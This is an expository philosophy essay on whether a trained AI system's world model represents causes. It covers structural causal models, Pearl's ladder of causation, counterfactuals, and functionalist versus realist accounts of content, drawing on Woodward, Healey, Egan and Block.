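# Learned World Models and Causal Models: What an AI System's Internal Model Represents

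## Causal models, counterfactuals and learned world models

A world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system can use to track the environment's state or predict the effects of actions. People seem to have one, since they don't need to step in front of a train to know that it would hit them. Engineers now deliberately train world models for robots and game-playing programs. Many researchers also suspect that AI systems trained for other tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text, learn something similar.

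Suppose a trained system contains a world model, and an engineer has described everything the model does: the predictions it yields for each input, the actions those predictions lead to, and how the behaviour changes when someone alters the internals. People disagree about whether this description settles what the model represents, including whether it represents causes or only regularities that were good enough for the job. On one view, the description leaves nothing out. On another, two systems could do the same work even if one contained a correct causal picture of the world and the other contained a wrong one, or none. To state the disagreement precisely, we need an exact notion of a causal model, which comes from statistics and computer science, and some notion of what makes one thing represent another, which comes from philosophy.

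### Structural causal models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill and three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other variables are yes-or-no. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. The graph contains less information than the equations, since an arrow from gas level to flame shows that the flame depends on the gas level but not how. A cause is "direct" only relative to the chosen variables, because a more detailed model could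 include further steps between the knob and the gas level.

The general definition adds chance. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build a structural causal model from four ingredients. There are background variables U, whose values come from outside the model, and there are the variables V that the model is about. Each variable in V has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, or parents, and its own background terms:

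vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The last part of the model is a probability distribution over the background variables U, which are the only source of randomness. If no chain of causes loops back on itself, the values of U and the equations determine every other variable. A background variable that appears in two equations is a latent variable, an unobserved common cause that can make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

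Conditioning and intervening on such a model are easy to confuse. Conditioning on X = x keeps the model as it is and considers only the cases in which X came out as x. Intervening, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this removes the arrows pointing into X. For example, someone who sees a low flame on a connected, ignited grill can conclude that the knob is at low. If they instead produce the low flame by pouring on kerosene and lighting it, they can conclude nothing about the knob from the flame, though the meat comes out rare either way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of lights in a window, which suggest that somebody is home unless you switched them on yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats an intervention as any causal process that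 is suitably external to the system, whether or not a person carries it out.

Conditioning and intervening can even give opposite answers about whether something helps or harms. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease, and 95% of those resistant patients have hypertension, while no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. The drug raises a resistant patient's chance of survival from 70% to 100%, but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. In the resulting records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to live anyway. A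 system that based its advice on these survival rates alone would recommend a drug that causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns what would happen in general, or next time, while a counterfactual concerns how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something in it had been different.

Let Y = 2X + U, where U averages 0 and is independent of X. In one case we observe X = 1 and Y = 3. We can calculate what Y would have been in that case if X had been 0 in three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction.

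1. Infer the background term from what happened. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, in this case U = 1.
2. Intervene: replace the equation for X with X = 0.
3. Recompute with the same background term: Y = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.

So Y would have been 1, whereas the average of Y under do(X = 0) is 0. The two answers differ because the observed case gives information about its own U. For linear models, the general rule in Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* is to add the coefficient times the change in X to the observed Y, which gives 3 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 1 here.

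An experimenter could find the 0 without knowing the equation, by setting X to 0 in many fresh cases and averaging. No such experiment could find the 1, because it depends on the equation and on the assumption that U would have stayed the same. Pearl attributes this limitation to the fact that a patient who died after treatment cannot be tested again without it. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each patient has a 50% chance of surviving. Now suppose instead that the drug reverses each patient's outcome, saving everyone who would have died without it and killing everyone who would have lived. A trial finds 50% survival in both arms in either case, but the drug caused a treated patient's death only in the second.

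If one machine chooses treatments using the inert-drug model and another uses the reversing-drug model, they will predict the same survival rates and perform equally well. The models differ only on counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient who died would have lived if treated differently. A description of the two models therefore has to include what each one implies about such questions in order to distinguish them.

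Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues that people reason about counterfactuals without written equations, using a mental model that can generate events, which they can intervene on to simulate what follows. In his experiments, people watch ball A strike ball B, which then rolls through a gate, and judge whether A caused it. On his account, they imagine the scene without A and simulate B's path using intuitive physics, with some noise because they are unsure where B would have gone. If B misses the gate in three out of four simulations, they should be about 75% confident that A was the cause. Across 18 animations, one group's causal ratings correlated at 0.96 with another group's ratings of whether B would have missed without A. Other clips give stronger evidence because the balls interact identically and only what would have happened without A differs.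 In one clip, B would have run into an obstacle even without A, while in the matching clip it would have gone through the gate. People judged that A prevented B from going through only in the matching clip, so they could not have based their answers on the balls' motions alone.

### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did the most to develop this framework, ranks causal questions on three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* matches them with seeing, doing and imagining. The drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues gives a number for each rung.

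| Rung | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | P(Y = 1 ∣ X = 1) | 74% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | P(Y = 1 ∣ do(X = 1)) | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went untreated and died, how many would have lived with the drug? | P(Yₓ₌₁ = 1 ∣ X = 0, Y = 0) | 2% |

The subscript in the bottom row marks the value Y would have taken under the intervention X = 1, and the terms after the bar describe what actually happened. The expression therefore combines two incompatible courses of events, which the notation of the lower rungs cannot express.

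Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and anyone who can answer interventional questions can also answer questions of association. Moving up the ranking is harder. A shop's sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung almost always leave answers on higher rungs undetermined unless one adds assumptions about the causal structure. An answer is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. In the linear example, the observed X and Y made the counterfactual identifiable only because the equation was already given.

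The ladder ranks questions, and a system's answers alone don't establish its rung. A program might give the correct answer of 25% because it models the mechanism of the disease, or because someone stored the result of a trial in it.

### Three uses of "world model"

The idea of an internal model is older than the mathematics of causation. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his suggestion that such an organism could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and so react more safely and competently. In Craik's description, the model resembles the world and the organism uses it to choose. A well-made scale model does both, so it is easy to miss that a model could do one without the other.

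Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but the method did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models. Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn a model from data, but they also made the meaning of "world model" less precise. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) complains that researchers use the term inconsistently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus even on what a world model should predict. At least three uses of the term need to be distinguished.

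In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a world model is usually a separately trained simulator. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces this use to Ha and Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2018 that an agent learn a compressed simulator of its surroundings and plan with it, though the Shanghai team finds the same loop of learning, planning and acting in Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. In the usual design, as Oh describes it, an encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A recurrent component combines that state with the latest action and a running summary of the past, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and a decoder can turn the prediction back into an image. Repeating the prediction step produces a rollout, an imagined future that requires no real-world trials. Dreamer (2019) learned its policy, or rule for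 choosing actions, entirely from such rollouts. In robotics, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes learned simulators that substitute for physical practice during training, and others that rank a robot's candidate behaviours before it moves.

Yann LeCun has proposed world models that predict future latent states without reconstructing pixels, which he argues wastes capacity on lighting and other irrelevant details. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how this approach can fail. If the encoder maps every observation to the same constant, the next latent state is perfectly predictable, but the model contains no information about the world. LeWorldModel, a recent system of this kind, guards against this collapse by pushing its latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a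 model represents the world when the model also learns the latent states it predicts.

Zhu also distinguishes video predictors trained without action labels from simulators that take the action as an input. A video predictor of this kind averages over whatever the people or robots in the footage did, so it stays on the ladder's bottom rung. A simulator that takes the action as an input is closer to answering "what if I do this?" But the actions in its training log are still observations, like the doctors' prescriptions, and whoever chose them may have been reacting to something that isn't in the log.

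Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often use "world model" to mean an internal record of the current state, with no forecasting involved. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. On their definition, the network uses this model if it first computes the position from camera input and then controls the motors from that position, and if the computed position matches the one obtained by simplifying the real room directly. They add conditions to rule out cases in which the match is a trivial consequence of the data or the task, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Researchers have looked for a world model of this kind,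 a representation of the board, in language models that play Othello. Quanta Magazine reports that what they recover looks less like one coherent board than like a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. Even a perfect representation of the board would record only its current state, without any causal relations.

The remaining use, the implicit world model, is the hardest to define. An agent may have no identifiable simulator and still choose actions as if it had predicted their results. Zhu remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world, and some theorists have shown how to extract a model of an environment's transitions from a sufficiently capable policy. Agent designers now try to produce such models deliberately. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), most systems treat the world model as an external module, as the web-browsing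 agent WebDreamer does when it simulates how a site will respond. This requires extra computation, and the simulator may not match the policy that uses it. The paper instead proposes training the agent itself to plan with a model of what comes next. Such a model is implicit in the sense that it is not a separate module, even though the agent is trained to have it.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Finding the Othello board inside a network shows that the network records the state of the game, but leaves open whether any part of it predicts the effect of a move. The Shanghai team makes a similar point about video generators, which can produce realistic futures while failing to preserve hidden state or causal structure. An agent can also succeed at a task without its latent state mirroring the real one. Zhu calls a latent state control-sufficient if an agent that relies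 on it can do as well as one with the full history of observations. Such a state can still represent different real situations as the same.

### Content and the possibility of error

The content of a representation is what it is about, and this determines what would make it correct or mistaken. If a robot vacuum cleaner's internal map places it in the kitchen when it is in the hall, the robot will turn at the wrong moment, and the obvious explanation is that the map was wrong. This explanation works only if the map is about the robot's position even when it gets that position wrong.

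Correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on an old argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it, one problem is that a dog causes the state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and nothing in that causal chain singles out the dog as what the state is about. A worse problem is that a horse can cause the same state on a dark evening. We want to call that an error, but if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one means "dog, or horse in bad light" and was right about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also applies to machine learning, where "representation" usually means any internal encoding that proves useful. Landau and Keren accept that usage in engineering, but they object when researchers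 conclude from similarities between networks' internal encodings that the networks represent the structure of reality.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition on representation, describes a hypothetical network that almost implements a simple algorithm, one step of which checks whether two inputs are the same. For a few pairs of inputs that differ, the part of the network that does the checking enters the state that normally accompanies a match, and the network gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that this part misrepresents the inputs as the same, and that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label. But this interpretation uses the simple algorithm as the standard, and someone has to justify choosing it over a messier algorithm that the network implements perfectly, including its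 mistakes.

A causal model on paper gets much of its content from its author. In a model of a grill, "flame" stands for the flame because the person who wrote the equations stipulated it. If the equations make the flame depend on the knob, the model is wrong if turning the knob on the actual grill leaves the flame as it was. Philosophers disagree over how much endorsing such a model commits one to, and McDonald opens *Causal Models and Metaphysics* by complaining that they have done relatively little to find out. In a trained network, nobody stipulated which internal states stand for which variables, or whether the relations among them are causal claims. Some of the states may not describe anything. *Mental Representation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs. A state inside a network that chooses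 treatments might mean "this drug works" or only "give this drug", an instruction that could be bad without being false.

Suppose a network trained on the invented drug's patient records has an internal quantity equal to 0.74 for treated patients. This is exactly the survival rate among patients whose doctors chose the drug, but it is far above the survival rate to expect if everyone were given the drug, which is 0.25. The number and the records are the same under both readings, so the natural place to look for a difference is in whether the network uses the number to fill in a table of past cases or to prescribe treatment.

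## The view that what a causal model does settles what it represents

On the functional account, the way a system uses a causal model determines what the model represents. The network trained on the hospital's records is an easy case for this account. If the network only fills in a table of past cases, its 0.74 stands for the survival rate in those cases and is correct. If it goes on to prescribe the drug to everybody because 0.74 is high, the number stands for the survival rate to expect from treating everybody and is far too high. The account doesn't require a special connection between the number and one of these quantities, because the network's use of the number determines which quantity would make it correct. The number can therefore be wrong, which an account based on correlation alone could not allow.

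The philosophers with the best arguments for this view were mostly not thinking about neural networks, and the most influential of them was not offering a theory of content.

### Judging causal thinking by its usefulness

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argues in *A Functional Account of Causation* (2014) that we should understand causal thinking through its goals and purposes. The paper began as a deliberately provocative talk, and its full published title calls usefulness "the Only Standard That Matters". Woodward rejects two other standards, metaphysical theories of what causation ultimately is and agreement with people's intuitions about cases.

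In a common example of such an intuition, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and the bottle shatters. Many philosophers think any theory of causation must reproduce the verdict that Suzy's rock was the cause. In *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, a summary of his later book, Woodward instead says that people who give this verdict are reporting their own judgment and predicting that others will share it. Experiments can test that prediction, and it is sometimes wrong.

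Woodward evaluates causal reasoning by how well it serves people's purposes, rather than by intuition. One of the most important of these purposes is to discover relationships that people can use for manipulation and control. A causal judgement is correct, in large part, if judging that way leads to such relationships. This fits the interventionism of his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, on which, very roughly, X causes Y when suitable manipulations of X are associated with changes in Y. A doctor who concludes from the hospital's records that the drug saves lives clearly fails this test, since acting on that conclusion would lead to more deaths.

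The usefulness of causal thinking depends on how the world is, not on what people find convenient, so someone can be wrong about it. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) list some of the features a system needs for causal reasoning to work on it. Some of its variables have to be statistically independent of one another, it has to have parts that can change separately, and something outside it has to be able to act on it in the way an intervention does. Whether a system has these features is an empirical matter, and a system can obey strict laws and still lack them. They give an example from general relativity and conclude that a law linking X to Y is not enough to make X a cause of Y.

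Some philosophers still suspect that a theory built on human purposes must make causation itself depend on an agent's perspective. Huw Price accepts that conclusion. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues against it, partly by drawing on Woodward. On DeWitt's view, our concerns and practices identify which relations we call causal, but those relations exist whatever our perspective. That seems the better position for applying the functional account to machines, because an engineer checking whether a network has a drug's effect right needs that effect not to depend on the network's perspective.

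*Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (Woodward 2014) presents interventionism as a contribution to methodology, meaning how to reason about causes and judge the results, and not as a set of claims about what causation is. Someone could accept all of it and still hold that a causal belief gets its content in a quite different way, for instance from the events that originally produced it. *Sketch of some themes for a pragmatist philosophy of science* (Woodward 2020) comes a little closer to the question of representation, connecting current philosophy of science with the classical pragmatists' scepticism about overly literal understandings of representation. That scepticism still falls well short of a theory of content, which has to come from other work.

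### From usefulness to content

Like Woodward, the philosopher of physics Richard Healey starts from the idea that the primary role of causal concepts is to guide action (*A Pragmatist Perspective on Causation, Laws and Explanation*, 2021). He applies this idea to quantum mechanics. For example, two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each measure the polarisation of one photon from an entangled pair. If they measure along the same axis, their results always match. So Bob's result perfectly predicts Alice's, and if Bob had got the opposite result, Alice would have too.

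Healey (2014), in *Causality and Chance in Relativistic Quantum Field Theories*, denies that either result causes the other. Bob can choose which axis to measure along, but neither he nor anyone else can set the outcome without disrupting the experiment. If an intervention on Bob's result makes no sense, then the probability of Alice's result given do(Bob's result) is not well defined, and "if Bob had got the opposite result" has no causal reading. (For readers who think such an intervention is conceivable, Healey also argues from the symmetry between the two results.) More generally, he holds that a precise physical theory will not use causal notions at all, and that causal structure "emerges only when one adopts the perspective of a physically situated agent" who is thinking of applying the theory.

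Healey's *A Neopragmatist Intervention in Science* (2025) makes the claim about content rather than causation. It rejects the assumption that the function of a statement is to represent some state of affairs. Healey says that the word "probability" represents probability, but that what it represents is the wrong question to ask. He thinks we learn more by asking what people do with probabilities, and answers that they use them as advice on how strongly to expect each possible outcome when they cannot find out more directly. On this view, a fair coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads just before the toss, even if the exact state of the universe already fixes the result, because nobody could find out what that state is.

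Healey then adopts an inferentialist account of meaning, on which a claim gets its content from its use, particularly from the inferences that lead to it and from it. The more reliable those inferences are, the more content the claim has. He needs this account for physics, where a claim about a particle's position, for example, has well-defined content only in surroundings that make the relevant inferences reliable. No surroundings give well-defined content to both a precise claim about a particle's position and a precise claim about its momentum. Healey still calls claims true, but only in the minimal sense that the statement that the drug kills is true if and only if the drug kills.

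If content comes in degrees for particles, it presumably does for network states too. A state that supported reliable conclusions about a single intervention would have a little causal content, and it would have much more if it supported them about a wide range of interventions. Whether a network represents causes would then often have no yes-or-no answer.

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, applies a similar approach to models in the head, starting from how scientists use models on paper. You can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show somebody how three Lithuanian cities are positioned relative to each other. The pepper mill represents Kaunas only while you are using it that way. Physicists developed the Ising model to study magnetism, and social scientists now use it too, although nothing in its equations determines which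 of these subjects it is about. Pesonen concludes that there is no point in asking whether a model represents a target without asking who is using it and for what, and that a model is good if it is adequate for that purpose.

Pesonen defends a strong version of this view, on which a model could in principle represent its target even if no part of it corresponded to anything real, provided that it allowed somebody to draw useful conclusions about the target. In practice, Pesonen adds, a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial conclusions without capturing something important about the target, such as its causal structure. The two claims are compatible, though people who think representation consists in correspondence will see the second as a concession to their view. Correspondence with the world may explain why a model is useful, even if it isn't what makes the model a representation.

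A scientist can declare what a model represents, but a brain can't settle what its own models represent this way, because declaring something already requires thoughts with content. Pesonen replaces the declaration with goal-directed activity and uses reinforcement learning to show how this might work. Suppose you are given a new task at work. Your surroundings are the same but your goals have changed, so your old habits now lead you astray. A creature that had stored only the value of each action in each situation would have to relearn slowly, overwriting skills it might need again. People seem instead to keep separate predictive models for separate contexts. On Pesonen's account, which draws on the neuroscientist Etienne Koechlin, the brain picks a model that fits the available cues, keeps checking its predictions, and switches to another if they keep failing. What the model represents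 depends on the context in which the brain selects it.

This also gives Pesonen a notion of error, since a model has gone wrong when its predictions diverge from what the agent observes. Pesonen acknowledges that this check compares predictions with observations and never compares the model directly with reality. That is a real limitation for the hospital network, because if it only predicts outcomes for patients whose doctors chose the treatment, the observations will keep agreeing with 0.74 for as long as the doctors keep prescribing as they do.

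### The argument in premises

Put together, these views yield an argument that none of the three gives in quite this form.

1. Causal thinking serves purposes, chiefly prediction, control and explanation, and the right way to judge it is by how well it serves them.
2. A state's content depends only on the inferences and actions that it supports.
3. Content is causal, and not just predictive, to the extent that it supports conclusions about what would follow from interventions and about how particular cases would otherwise have turned out.
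4. A complete description of what a model does covers all of these conclusions, including those that nobody ever has occasion to draw.
5. Therefore a complete description of what a model does leaves nothing open about which causes it represents.

Woodward argues for the first premise, and Healey and Pesonen for something close to the second. The third reflects Pearl's ladder.

The fourth premise is generous, and it has to be for the argument to work. Without it, a defender of the functional account would have to say that the machine with the inert-drug model and the machine with the reversing-drug model represent the same thing. That looks wrong, since they differ over what would have happened to particular patients. Now suppose that neither machine can draw a conclusion about a particular patient, and that nothing in either would use one. On the functional account, the difference between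 the models then exists only in the engineers' notes, which I think most engineers would accept.

Critics attack the second premise. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) takes up David Hume's idea that the notion of a cause comes from something we experience. The paper grants that an account of useful intervention concepts can succeed on its own terms. But if such an account leaves out this experiential origin, it has changed the theory of what causal content is, and if it keeps it, it still has to explain how people acquire the notion. A full psychology of human causal understanding would have to relate how causes appear to us to the roles we learn for them. This is a fair point about people, but it weakens the functional account of a trained network much less, unless one thinks that nothing can represent a cause without having felt something.

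### Two controllers for one grill

The conclusion implies that two systems with the same dispositions represent the same causes, however different they are inside. Many people find this hard to accept.

Two controllers could be built for the gas grill and its three equations. The first stores the equations and calculates each answer by multiplying. The second stores a table that lists how the meat turns out in each case. There are 32 ways to set the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and the meat. For each of these, the gas level can be left to its usual causes or forced to one of its four values, and the same goes for the flame, so the table has 32 × 5 × 5 = 800 rows. To predict what would happen if someone produced a low flame with kerosene, the first controller does the calculation and the second looks up the row. They give the same answer in this case and in the other 799.

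On the functional account, both controllers represent the flame as a cause of the meat's cooking. The usual objection is that the table only lists results and has no part that stands for the dependence of cooking on the flame. A defender can question what such a part would add, since both controllers work equally well for cooking the meat, predicting how it will turn out, and finding out why it is raw.

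The two controllers do behave differently if the grill changes. Suppose a mechanic fits a pilot light, so that gas always ignites. The first controller needs one new equation, Flame = Gas level. The second has to find and correct the affected rows among the 160 in which nobody has forced the flame. If the controllers learn from experience, the first could probably adjust after a few observations, while the second might need many. A defender of the functional account can count this difference in what they do as a difference in what they represent. That reply is legitimate, but the defender has to repeat it each time a critic points to an inner difference that seems to matter, finding a disposition that goes with it and adding that to the description. As the list grows, the claim that dispositions settle content becomes easier to defend but less interesting, because hardly any two systems with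 different insides will match on every disposition.

A related worry is that one can use a model without accepting it. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who rounds every number in a calculation to make it easier, without believing that the values are whole numbers. The functional account can handle this case if it covers more than the one calculation. Someone who is only rounding will bring back the decimals when the stakes are higher, unlike someone who thinks the values are whole numbers. Similarly, a trained network's behaviour on its usual task is not enough evidence of what its model represents.

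### The circularity objection

Leong also raises a more basic difficulty. To call causal thinking useful is to compare how things go with it and how they would have gone without it, and the second half is a counterfactual. So anyone who defends counterfactual thinking by its usefulness is already using it. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual thinking, but is not very troubled by this. Leong grants that circular reasoning is "less than ideal", but argues that any chain of justification that doesn't loop eventually ends at a claim with no further justification, which may be no better.

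The circle reaches the functional account at two places. One is the first premise, which relies on usefulness. The other is the notion of a disposition, since a description of what a model does includes what it would do in situations that never arise. Nor does the appeal to interventions help, because, as Healey notes, interventionists characterise interventions in explicitly causal terms. (For causal Bayesian networks there is even a proof of a related circularity.)

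In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a prize-winning reply, the LessWrong writer tailcalled tries to reduce the circularity by separating causation from counterfactuals. On this view, causation is real, and counterfactuals are edited versions of a causal system that we make up to query it. The argument that causation is real starts from physics, whose laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, even though entropy has been rising throughout the history of the universe. A history picked at random from those the laws allow would almost certainly not show this steady rise, but one that started in an orderly state and evolved forwards would. tailcalled takes this as a reason to think that earlier states really generate later ones.

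Next, suppose someone about to deploy an AI must choose between two programs that behave identically, except that the first follows causal decision theory in some situations where the second does not. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing whichever action would bring about the best expected consequences. If the program affects the world only through its outputs, the first program picks the output with the highest expected utility in each of those situations, so deploying it has at least as good an expected result as deploying the second.

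The proof rests on three assumptions, and tailcalled admits that none of them is realistic. The program must interact with the world only through its inputs and outputs, it must have unlimited computing power, and whoever chooses it must care only about consequences. The first assumption fails if, for example, the code is public, because other people could then read it, predict what the program will choose, and act on that prediction beforehand. Causal decision theory can do badly in such situations.

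Even with the assumptions granted, the person choosing the code is comparing what would happen with each program, which is counterfactual thinking again. A commenter on the post similarly objected that one already needs a decision theory to decide whether one decision theory outperforms another. tailcalled therefore turns to evolution, which involves no comparing. Evolution produces enormous numbers of slightly different organisms, and some reproduce more than others. The argument then doesn't need the claim that agents *do better* by reasoning causally, only that agents which reason causally replicate more and so become more common. This would be true whether causal reasoning was responsible for the replication or was just a side effect. But tailcalled, as someone who thinks causally, finds the causal version more enlightening, and grants that here Leong's circularity perhaps "sneaks back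 a bit".

A description of selection avoids circularity only if it leaves out usefulness, which the functional account needs. Suppose that a gene for causal reasoning sat next to a gene for resistance to some disease, and that organisms usually inherited the two together. Causal reasoners would become more common even if their reasoning did them no good, just as the hospital patients who took the drug survived more often because of who they were. The fact that causal reasoners replicate more therefore doesn't show that causal reasoning is useful. To show that, we would have to add that they replicate more *because* they reason causally, which is itself a causal claim.

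The reply does, however, give causal thinking an origin that doesn't presuppose causal thinking, because selection doesn't depend on anybody having the concept of a cause. If organisms that tracked causes left more descendants, they did so long before anyone could describe the process. Leong says much the same, and regards our use of counterfactuals as ultimately an evolutionary adaptation. Our explanation of the process is still circular, since we have to use causal concepts to give it. That is a serious problem for somebody who hoped to define causal content without mentioning causes, or to persuade a sceptic who refuses to reason causally at all, but a much smaller one for somebody who wants to know which causal model a particular network contains. A description of the network that uses causal concepts can still be wrong about the network, just as a grammar of English written in English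 can be wrong about English.

The features listed by Weinberger and colleagues might reduce the circularity further, because selection would have had to exploit them. We can describe one of them, the statistical independence of two variables, without mentioning causes. But the list also includes the possibility of intervention-like processes and systematic relationships between probability and causation, and nobody can describe those in purely statistical terms.

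Training resembles natural selection in that nothing in the process has to think about the alternatives. An algorithm adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, without having to consider what would have happened with other weights. Training can therefore supply a purpose without anyone stipulating what each internal state means, but that purpose may not be the right one. The hospital network's training rewarded accurate predictions about past patients, and by that standard 0.74 is correct. If the hospital then lets the network prescribe, the number is wrong for that use. On the functional account, the standard is set by present use, whereas on theories that tie content to a system's history, it may be set by the training.

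### Content as a gloss

One response to such conflicts is to deny that there is a single correct answer, whether settled by the network's history or by its present use. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), which divides an explanation in computational cognitive science into two parts. The first, the theory proper, specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and internal structures that compute it, and the facts about the mechanism's normal surroundings that make the computation worth doing. Content in the everyday sense belongs to the second part, which Egan calls an intentional gloss. Theorists add it to show how the computation relates to the ability they set out to explain.

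Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr proposed a mechanism that takes an array of light intensities, smooths it, computes a kind of second derivative, and marks where the result crosses zero, which is where the intensity changes sharply. In our surroundings, sharp changes often come from the edges of objects, so a theorist describes the mechanism as representing edges. If the same changes came from shadows in other surroundings, the mechanism would compute exactly the same function, but a theorist would describe it as representing shadows. Unlike the mathematical description, this gloss depends on the surroundings and on what the theorist is trying to explain.

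On Egan's view, the two grill controllers have different theories proper, because one multiplies and the other looks up a row, but they can have the same gloss, since both glosses explain how someone is able to cook dinner. We can therefore say that the controllers differ in an important way inside without saying that they represent different things. We also no longer need to keep adding dispositions to the list until every inner difference shows up as a difference in content.

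Karen Neander, who defended a theory that grounds content in biological function, objected in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* (2015) that a position like Egan's is unstable and collapses into one of its rivals. If facts about the mechanism determine which glosses are acceptable, then those facts seem to provide everything that a realist about content wants, and Egan is a realist who uses different terms. If only the theorist's convenience determines which glosses are acceptable, then nothing inside the system is about anything, and the view amounts to eliminativism, the denial that there are any mental contents, while still allowing people to talk as if there were.

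Neander also had a positive reason for thinking that the facts settle more about what a state represents than Egan allows. A toad snaps at worms and at worm-shaped strips of cardboard that move lengthwise. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a worm, food, or just something long and thin moving lengthwise. Neander thought the neuroscience favours the last, because it explains how a toad picks out its prey in terms of those visible features and the cells whose function is to respond to them. If the science relies on one of these contents and not the others, the choice between them is more than a gloss on the science.

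Egan's best answer is that a gloss has to satisfy two constraints, and each side of the dilemma involves only one of them. First, a gloss has to fit the mechanism's actual relations to its surroundings, so a theorist cannot call Marr's mechanism a detector of melodies. Several glosses usually meet that constraint, and the theorist then has to choose the one that suits the ability the theory is meant to explain, which people could describe before there was any theory. We want to know how an animal sees the edge of a table, so we call the mechanism's output "edge" and count it as a mistake when a shadow sets it off. This view differs from Neander's kind of realism because no single natural relation between states and things fixes content in every case, and the causal explanation would be complete without the gloss. It also differs from eliminativism, because the internal structures are real,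 the mathematical function they compute is essential to them, and a gloss can be wrong.

This seems to escape the dilemma as an account of how cognitive scientists talk, but it works less well for the theorists' own thoughts. If a state has everyday content only because some theorist glosses it, then the theorist's thought about the state would need a gloss too, and so on. Pesonen gave up stipulation to avoid the same kind of regress. The regress is less of a problem for a trained network, because the engineers are outside the network and we can take their thoughts for granted.

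Few people dispute that an animal sees and that a theory of vision should explain how, but the hospital network has no ability that everyone agreed on in advance. An auditor who wants to know why the network's records are so accurate will read the 0.74 as the survival rate among patients whose doctors chose the drug. Another auditor, who wants to know why patients began to die when the network took over prescribing, will read the same number as a false expectation about what the drug does. On Egan's view, both readings can be good, and auditors who agree about the computation and the hospital have no further fact about the network to disagree about.

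## The view that representing causes takes more than use

Many philosophers would say that Egan's two auditors still have something to disagree about. On their view, the network's 0.74 is either a false claim about what the drug does or a true claim about the patients who happened to get it, regardless of the auditors' interests. They also doubt that listing everything the network does with the number would show which claim it is. Some think the network's parts must also be arranged like the things they stand for, while others think it matters how the network came to have those parts. A third group tries to say which features of the world a causal model must match to be true.

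### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument against judging by use alone is in Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a typed test of fixed length, such as an hour, and store the list in a machine. The list is finite because a person can type only so many characters in that time. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and sends the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

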